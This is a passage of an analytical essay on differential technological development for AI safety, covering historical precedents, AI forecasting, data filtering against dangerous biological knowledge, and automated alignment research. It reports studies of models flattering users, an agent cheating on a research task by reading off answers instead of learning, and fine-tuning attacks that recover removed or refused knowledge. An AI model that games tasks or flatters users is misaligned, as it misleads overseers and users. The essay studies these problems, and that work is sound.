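The United States built nuclear weapons long before it fitted them with coded locks. In June 1962, seventeen years after Hiroshima, President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in NATO's forces in Europe. By then the United States had about 25,000 warheads. The military resented the locks because officers saw them as one more thing that could fail in a war. The navy's missile submarines did not need an equivalent code from outside the submarine until the 1990s, and Britain secured its air-dropped bombs with a simple key until it retired them in 1998.

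Cryptography offers a precedent for developing defences ahead of a threat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a powerful quantum computer could break the most widely used encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024, before anyone was known to have built such a computer. The early start also left time to find flaws. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break one promising candidate in about an hour, before NIST had standardised it.

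Even so, 2024 may have been late. The cryptographer Michele Mosca points out that secrets are at risk whenever

x + y > z,

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the old encryption, and z is how long until a quantum computer can break it. Suppose a hospital takes eight years to switch and its records must stay private for another twenty. If it started in 2024, some records would be exposed by any such computer built before 2052, because a thief could copy the encrypted files now and read them later.

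The prospect of substitutes can make restraint easier to accept, as it did for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for replacements but scaled back the search around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes within about five years if there were a market for them. Governments agreed on the treaty the next year, which gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes.

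CFCs had been on sale for more than fifty years by then, which supports Sandbrink and colleagues' view that changing the relative timing of technologies can help even after a harmful one has spread. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those too.

### Where AI is similar and where it differs

The delays between warning and action were long in most of these cases:

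| Protection | Warning or first danger | Binding rule or agreed standard | Delay | Had the danger already arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon locks | 1945 | 1962 | 17 years | Yes |
| CFC controls | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | Yes |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | 1994 | 2024 | 30 years | No |
| American DNA screening | 2002 | 2026, for federally funded buyers | 24 years | Yes |
| American gain-of-function limits | 2011 | 2014 pause, 2026 prohibition | 3 and 15 years | Yes |
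| Mirror-life restraint | 2024 | None yet | – | No |

Quantum-resistant encryption standards took the longest, at thirty years, but they still came before quantum computers that could break existing encryption, because those computers are so hard to build. AI developers are unlikely to have that long. The takeoff in Gan's racing model lasts 18 months, which is how long the White House took to replace its DNA screening rule after ordering a new one. Any law needed for AI safety during a fast takeoff would probably have to be in force before the takeoff starts.

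AI safeguards have the same incentive problem as DNA screening. A company that turns away suspicious customers bears the cost, while the public gets most of the benefit. American officials used research grants to influence DNA buyers. For AI companies, government contracts might work better, since companies that want to sell to the state have to accept its terms.

Mirror life is a poor precedent for AI as a whole, because more than a billion people already use AI and its developers have investors who expect a return. Mirror life may be a better precedent for capabilities that nobody sells yet. For instance, developers who filter dangerous biological data out of AI training give up little revenue. The longer they wait to do this, the more likely some customer will depend on the capabilities that data provides.

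Adoption could be much faster in AI than in these other fields. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard for all its users in a day, while landlords would have to fit air filters one building at a time. This doesn't apply to models with published weights, or to protections outside the model, such as software patches that thousands of hospitals and power companies have to install themselves.

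These comparisons may make deliberate steering look easier than it is, because people remember the successes. Writers often cite the ozone treaty and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering after a voluntary pause of several months. They less often mention that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Some successes are also overlooked, since nobody notices a pandemic that screening prevented. A fairer test would take every serious warning that scientific advisers gave in some period, such as the 1970s, and count how often protection arrived in time.

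## Advancing understanding and judgement ahead of technical power

Better software would not have removed most of the delay in American DNA screening, because officials still had to decide what to require and of whom. Differential intellectual progress covers such cases because it applies the principle of differential technological development to understanding of any kind, as well as to technology.

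Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed the term in 2012. They thought a good outcome from superintelligence depended on solving problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone built the first such system. A funder looking only for protective devices would overlook both fields. The principle also covers strategy and institutional design, such as a plan for inspecting data centres without exposing trade secrets.

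Convergence Analysis, a research group, treats this idea as part of a broader one, differential progress, which also includes changes that need no new ideas. For example, people in many undemocratic countries already know about democracy, so introducing it there is mostly political work. The essayist Brian Tomasik thinks technology as a whole raises risk on average, and he tentatively suggests speeding up social science and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to it. Bostrom's original principle compares technologies only with one another, so it does not cover this proposal.

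### Why judgement has to keep up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the main argument with a thought experiment in which the century of progress after 1925 took only ten years. The United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

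If technology had advanced ten times faster while human thought and institutions kept their usual pace, people would have had a tenth of the time to think about each new development, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If thought and institutions had sped up tenfold too, the same events would just have happened sooner. Forethought expects AI to speed up technological progress by roughly a factor of ten.

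Good judgement also helps against dangers nobody has identified yet, which a vaccine can't do. And it helps with the rest of differential development, since somebody has to decide which technologies to advance.

One objection is that nobody can define wisdom well enough to fund it. A funder can at least test narrower skills such as calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. But that forecaster may still ask the wrong questions or work for a harmful cause.

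Better reasoning also helps people with bad aims, so it matters who has it. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each 10. Country A would win 60% of the time, but each government thinks its own chance is 70%. Each therefore expects to gain 60 by fighting, and no division of the territory can give both that much. With accurate forecasts, A would expect 50 and B would expect 30, so both would prefer any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70. If only A had the accurate forecast, it would accept 50, but B would still hold out for 60. Sharing the forecast makes peace possible here, though an aggressor could also use better forecasts to find a neighbour too weak to resist.

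Philosophers can use logic to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have no agreed way to check the premises themselves. They can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent without being able to show which belief to give up. This makes it hard for a funder to tell whether a philosophical project has made progress or only produced a persuasive argument.

### Whether economic growth helps

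If good judgement takes time, faster economic growth might be dangerous. Aschenbrenner's model suggested the opposite, because a richer society can spend more on protection. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that growth probably makes AI more dangerous. He thought safe AI would need a long series of insights, each depending on the one before, so extra researchers could not speed it up much. He thought people building unsafe AI could instead combine pieces that many teams had developed in parallel, and use computing power to make up for poor understanding.

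Suppose alignment needs 20 insights in sequence, and each takes a year however many people work on it. Building a dangerous AI takes 400 person-years of work, which any number of researchers can share. With 16 researchers, the AI takes 25 years, so alignment is ready five years before the AI is. If growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields, the AI takes 12.5 years, but alignment still takes 20.

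Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to speed up the economy. He did not recommend trying to slow it, since he expected such efforts to have very little effect. He accepted that growth would bring more money for safety research, but it would also bring more for AI research in general.

Katja Grace granted his other assumptions but replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth has the opposite effect. Unless the population also grows substantially, economic growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. In the example, if growth makes every researcher twice as productive, each insight takes six months. Alignment takes 10 years and the AI takes 12.5, so alignment still comes first.

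Grace is right about growth that only makes people more productive. But economic growth also funds more AI researchers and chips, and chips do little to help with conceptual problems. Much alignment research is now experimental, though, so it benefits more from computing power and extra staff than Yudkowsky expected in 2013.

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument depended on five claims all being true. He gave none of them more than a 50% chance, and all five together less than 1%. He roughly estimated that a 1% rise in productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse through this effect, and he expected growth to do far more good by reducing the risk of war. Yudkowsky replied that people can make anything look improbable, even the Moon landing, by splitting one route to it into a long list of conditions and ignoring the other routes. He thought the question was whether growth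 was good or bad on balance, however small the effect.

Elsewhere Christiano argued that overall progress matters little in the very long run, because people create nearly all the problems that could permanently harm civilisation, and faster progress brings forward those problems along with the solutions. If people in 1800 had had the world of 1900, they would have lived better, but later events would mostly have happened a century sooner. Some dangers don't depend on human progress, but he put the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens at less than 0.01% a year. He therefore considered differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as progress in general. He guessed that social science lowers risk on average and that the hard sciences raise it.

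### Forecasting with AI

AI can now do some of the thinking that this dispute assumed people would have to do. The best evidence so far comes from forecasting. A forecast lowers risk only if it concerns a real danger, reaches someone who can act in time, and changes what that person does.

According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), developers usually build an AI forecaster by adding a scaffold to a frontier model. The scaffold is a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to delegate work to other agents.

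In 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest run by a forecasting website, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its own test, ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports this finding and says he changed his own mind. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. (He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.)

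Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
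| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. A gap as wide as the one in early 2025 is therefore very unlikely, but either side could still have a modest lead. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Most bots are much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

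These results come mainly from questions about whether something will happen. People trying to lower risk also need to know what would happen if they acted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions. The experts he spoke to thought it was still worse at them than the best human forecasters.

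Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about what a decision would cause. Suppose an AI predicts that serious AI accidents are more likely if a government starts licensing developers. That may be because governments introduce licences when they see accidents coming, in which case the licences might still prevent some. Researchers can't rerun history to find out, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can distinguish the effects of a decision from the circumstances that prompted it. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes.

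Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. In November, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts doubt that this reveals a special problem. Differential development depends on knowing roughly when a dangerous capability will arrive, so consistently underestimating AI would leave too little time for protective work.

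Experiments are a useful test of AI policy analysis because they measure what an intervention caused. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares AI predictions with 3,068 results from 39 papers. More capable models seemed to do better, although fewer results postdated the newest models' training data. Decision-makers often have no randomised trial to consult, so an AI forecast can be useful to them even if it is only more accurate than human guesses.

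*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models news articles improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or drifted from the exact definitions in the question.

People made better forecasts with AI's help in a trial reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those who could consult an assistant that gave forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave none. Even an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment does not isolate the reason for the improvement.

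If many people rely on AI forecasts, they could all make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that different models tend to make similar forecasting errors, but it did not detect these errors spreading to forecasters on Metaculus. Those forecasters are experienced and care about calibration, so a busy official might be easier to mislead. Using several different models may help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different frontier models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not.

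### Fact-checking, deliberation and flattery

A fact-checking tool has to leave its users with more accurate beliefs, which is harder than giving correct verdicts. In a trial by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), people saw news headlines with verdicts from an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

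AI may correct false beliefs better through conversation than by giving verdicts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a conversation with each person. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

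Google DeepMind built a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement that all its members might support. The system then revises the draft in response to their criticism. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. Such a system could help citizens reach a decision in time, but a group can agree on something false or unjust. A tool for moral deliberation would also have to bring up considerations that nobody in the group had raised, without pushing everyone towards its own answer.

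The same skills can mislead people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The conspiracy trial went well partly because the researchers told the model to argue against false beliefs, and another operator could tell it to argue for them.

Chatbots may also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, flattering replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. People still rated those replies as better, so companies that train models on users' ratings have a reason to make the models more flattering.

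These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer factual errors. But greater capability alone will not remove the commercial incentive to make models that flatter users.

### When tools are easy to build and trust is hard to earn

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that building AI tools for understanding and judgement will become easier than checking that they are good and getting people to trust the ones that are. Two years before the paper, weak models were the main obstacle. Many useful tools are now possible, but too few people have worked on developing them. As AI takes over more of that work, anyone willing to pay for enough compute will be able to build a strong tool quickly.

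An early tool could win people's trust without deserving it. Suppose millions of people use one company's assistant to check the news, and it recommends the company's other products and disparages rival fact-checkers. A better tool might then attract few users, because people would ask the old one whether to switch. Forethought calls this trust lock-in. It wants outsiders to be able to audit these systems, and suggests that organisations without the money to build their own could publish evaluations of existing ones.

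A tool could also mislead people without anyone intending it or noticing. This danger is greatest in philosophy. If developers train a model to give explanations that people find enlightening, it may learn to produce a feeling of insight instead of true conclusions. Forethought worries that people could then make enormous decisions based on mistaken conclusions, such as mistreating conscious digital minds or handing over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious.

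The argument is convincing for forecasting, where a good tool can build a public record that people can check. For other tools, it doesn't explain how people will decide what to trust. The research on flattery suggests that many will choose an assistant that agrees with them, even if an honest one is available.

### Whether judgement can come early

AI has become good at code and mathematics partly because computers can check the results, by running tests on a program or a proof checker on a proof. Developers can score forecasts too, but normally only after waiting to see what happens. Forethought suggests training models only on data from before some past date and testing them on later events, which would let researchers score years of forecasts in a day. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for philosophy, so it may be among the last kinds of thinking in which people can safely rely on AI.

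Forecasting has not clearly advanced ahead of technical power either. AI forecasters caught up with skilled people in the same year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and de Neufville links their improvement to better general reasoning. Funding stronger reasoning to get better forecasts would probably speed up dangerous capabilities too. Funding uses of existing models, such as a forecasting service for a health ministry, would be safer. Developers can also speed up particular applications by choosing what to train models for.

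Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a path on which AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it can do very large tasks by itself. By the time superintelligence arrived, governments would have better forecasts and be more able to coordinate. On another path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough leads very quickly to superintelligence, and governments have to respond with roughly the institutions they have now. Forethought thinks people may be able to influence which path occurs, though it warns that early AI tools could also manipulate people.

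Early use may matter even if the tools are still mediocre, because people need time to learn when to rely on them. Forethought suggests collecting examples of wise decisions and recording researchers' discussions now, since AI can't speed up that kind of work much. An agency could start by giving an AI forecaster routine questions, such as how many people will need hospital beds next month. If the forecaster issued an urgent warning two years later, the agency's staff would already know how often it had been right when they decided whether to act.

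## Shaping what frontier models are good at

The frontier models on sale can both improve a health ministry's forecasts and write malware, though the ministry only needs the forecasts. The fourth premise requires developers to give useful skills a real advantage over dangerous ones. In a general-purpose model, that depends on how freely they can change its capability profile, which is how well it performs different kinds of task.

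### How uneven progress is

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human professional an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares horizons in several fields. In programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

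Abilities were therefore far apart but mostly rising together. If one ability is 50 times behind another and both double every four months, it is about 23 months behind. The same arithmetic limits how long a deliberate lead can last. If special training makes a model's horizon in some useful field four times longer than it would otherwise be, general progress would have produced the same ability two doublings, or eight months, later. A given lead is shorter when AI improves faster, so if horizons double every two months, this one lasts only four months.

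METR warns that these estimates are noisy and that it had data on very few fields with short horizons. Poor tools may also explain some of the weakness at computer use, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused three-quarters of the failures on one test. METR still calls AI abilities "jagged" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

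Abilities also seem closely linked. In Ren and colleagues' study, a single capability score explained at least 71% of the variation between chat models. Differences in the models' relative strengths could explain only part of the rest, because some of it was noise. But the models differed greatly in size, and bigger models tend to be better at everything. Relative strengths may matter more among models of similar size.

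### Bringing useful skills forward

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes three ways to speed up a chosen use of AI. The first is to prepare data and supporting software. Someone who wants AI to help officials avoid serious mistakes could collect past mistakes, have experts explain them, and devise a way to score a model's advice. Developers could train on this material as soon as a model was capable enough to benefit.

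The second approach is to build whatever else people need before they will use the tool, such as a good interface or a way to keep their data private. This shortens the time between a model gaining a skill and people benefiting from it, though it doesn't change what the model is good at. The third is to persuade companies and governments to reserve compute for the chosen use. Compute will matter more as AI takes over research, because changing research priorities will then mostly mean moving chips from one project to another.

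Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to build most of the valuable tools eventually, so outside help might bring a popular tool forward by only weeks or months. They think it could bring a neglected one forward by many months or even years. A funder can start speeding up tools alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require rivals to agree. They mostly leave out better learning algorithms, which usually improve too many skills at once to favour one application.

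Developers can also change what a model is good at by choosing what to train it on. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one chip to train small models for a single test. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of writing correct commands for other software, while Google's own finished version, trained for many uses, scored 67%. Pushing one narrow skill ahead of the others can therefore take little time and computing power. Harder skills improved much less, and almost all the agents' models did worse than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Brief training can improve a skill that a model nearly has, but it is a poor substitute for general ability.

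### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge by training a finished model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who has the weights can often recover it by fine-tuning (training the model a little more on new material). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether never teaching the model that knowledge works better.

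The researchers used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Their filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, and a small classifier could then check whether a flagged document was a concern. The term check cleared more than 90% of documents, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one model without any flagged documents, which removed about 8% of its main training data. For another, they restored some harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training.

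The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless themselves but indicate knowledge relevant to weapons. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated knowledge. It also remained largely effective through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. Attackers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps, and one of the best of these failed even after harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles.

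But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used, together with related material, cost its makers over $200,000. An attacker might not need to retrain the model, because the filtered models could answer questions when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

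Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to trick, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic language to avoid it. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also far weaker than frontier models, so the experiment is better evidence that a model's ignorance can last than that filtering can produce a competitive product.

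Later experiments have made removal more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a useful article. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering also became more effective as models grew.

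In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by interrupting normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing ability as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method, which steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of parameters that the developer can then remove. For the same loss of biology knowledge, this method kept more useful knowledge than filtering did, and it worked better when some documents were mislabeled.

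There is less evidence from models that scientists use. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left some viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

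Dangerous knowledge is easiest to remove when it comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data. Cybersecurity is a much harder case, because a model that knows nothing about attacking software will be bad at defending it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can work for such closely connected skills. It also asks whether a model could piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents, which becomes more plausible as models get better at reasoning.

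Commercial pressure is another obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always competitive, and that removing knowledge from a trained model prevents some good uses of that knowledge. A drug company may buy a rival's unfiltered model instead. One developer's restraint also does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable model from someone else.

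### A plan to restrict automated AI research

In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a policy for shaping what models are good at across the whole industry. Many plans for an international AI project would give it control of all frontier development. MacAskill objects that this would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

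He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, including chip design. Once AI can fully automate that work, he expects progress to become extremely fast. People would have little time to respond, and a company or country with a small lead could turn it into decisive power. He would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs above a certain size that aim to automate AI research or produce another potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered pathogens.

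In one version of the plan, companies would need permission for any large training run. In a looser version, they could train models without permission but would break the law if a model significantly improved the automation of AI research. MacAskill thinks either version could be enforced, because only a few companies can afford such runs. The project could audit models during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies.

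Governments would meanwhile pay for AI that helps with forecasting, policy analysis, moral deliberation and reaching agreements. Ideally, AI would become superhuman at these tasks before it became dangerous in general, as it did at chess. Companies could still make large profits, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race because they would get many of the benefits anyway.

One of the two main risks MacAskill names is that the rules might not cover every sufficiently dangerous capability. A reader of the essay also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. MacAskill compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though the law can't list every form of it. But fraud is rarely a by-product of an honest business, whereas a company that builds a better programming assistant is also building a better AI researcher. A strict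 rule might therefore ban some of the industry's most profitable products.

The other risk is that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model until it has a prohibited capability. The filtering experiments suggest that developers can make this difficult for some specialised knowledge. The ability to do AI research is harder to filter out, since much of it consists of programming, mathematics and planning, and a model without those skills would also be little use for policy analysis. MacAskill accepts that his plan might slightly increase the danger from harmful capabilities, but thinks the helpful capabilities could be worth it.

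The plan would also make safety research harder. A model that can't do machine-learning research can't run alignment experiments, so people outside the international project would lose one of the most useful tools for making AI safe.

### How well AI does alignment research

Alignment research is the hardest case for the fourth premise because it needs skills so similar to those of capability research. Training a small model to be more honest involves much the same work as training it to be better at mathematics. In both cases, an agent has to read earlier papers, choose data, write code and compare results.

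Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

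The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, but less well on programming, where it scored 0.47. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) tried one of the top methods on a production model, it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect the agents' ideas depend on peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with. Some agents also cheated. On a programming task, one ran the code and read off the right answers instead of learning from the weak teacher.

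In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten model faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had not seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

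In a more realistic trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the new version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A model can evidently do useful safety work on its successor, at least on known faults that an audit can detect.

Understanding models was harder for AI than retraining them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier agents on interpretability. The best agents came close to experts at finding the internal features that respond to a given concept, scoring about 93 to the experts' 99. They fell further behind when they had to use those features to change what a model wrote, scoring 31 to the experts' 58.

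On the capability side, Rank and colleagues found in March 2026 that the best agent brought small models to an average of 23.2% on seven tests, compared with 51.1% for the versions their developers had released. The best score had more than doubled with models released over the previous six months or so. The safety experiments compared agents' work with that of a few people working for hours or days, while Rank and colleagues compared it with the finished products of whole companies, so these results don't show that AI is better at safety research than at capability research.

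Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that AI had done the work, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are also a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since.

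### Why research that is hard to grade may lag

This weakness could hold back alignment more than capabilities. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why with a distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can check the answer, and fuzzy ones, where they may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful model will behave well when it has the chance to do serious harm, and they can't safely find out by giving it that chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

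Combining that evidence is difficult too. Suppose five studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all five would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions. After they are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain may also be mainly ones that reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues therefore worry that AI could produce a persuasive but mistaken safety case without intending to deceive anyone.

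Chen and colleagues add that feedback may slow down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Some serious faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 90% of the work in capability research is easy to grade, but only 50% in alignment research. If AI cuts the labour needed for gradable work to a tenth, capability research becomes about 5.3 times as fast with the same staff, and alignment research only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did all the gradable work instantly, alignment research would only double in speed. Reserving more compute for safety would help up to that limit, but to go further, researchers would have to make more of the work gradable or find a way to trust AI with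 the rest.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, favours the first approach and wants the safety community to build more benchmarks for its own research, since AI companies already have plenty for capabilities. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, agrees that running experiments suits current AI best, but he classes the design of benchmarks with conceptual work, which needs more judgement. People may therefore have to do much of it themselves for now. Wen and colleagues think that handing gradable problems to AI would give them time for this, and that better weak-to-strong methods might eventually help train AI for the fuzzier tasks.

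The choice of benchmark also affects how much of the benefit goes to safety. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that training a model to do well on one benchmark can also improve its other skills. A benchmark for running machine-learning experiments would probably help capability researchers just as much. A benchmark for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims should favour safety more, because few capability researchers need that skill.

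## Giving new capabilities to defenders first

When attackers and defenders need exactly the same skill, no choice of benchmark or training data can favour one over the other. Software security is the clearest case, because a model that finds flaws in code is as useful to a thief as to an engineer. But the model's developer can still decide who uses it first.

Defender-first access means letting the people who protect a system use a new capability before everyone else. It differs from building purely defensive tools such as air filters, which a company can safely sell to anyone. A model that finds security flaws gives defenders an advantage only while attackers have nothing as good, and only if defenders use that time well.

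### How long the window lasts

The defensive window runs from the day defenders get access until anyone can download a model with similar ability. Until then, developers keep the control over users that they lose with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. (A rival could also end the window early by selling an equally capable model without good safeguards.)

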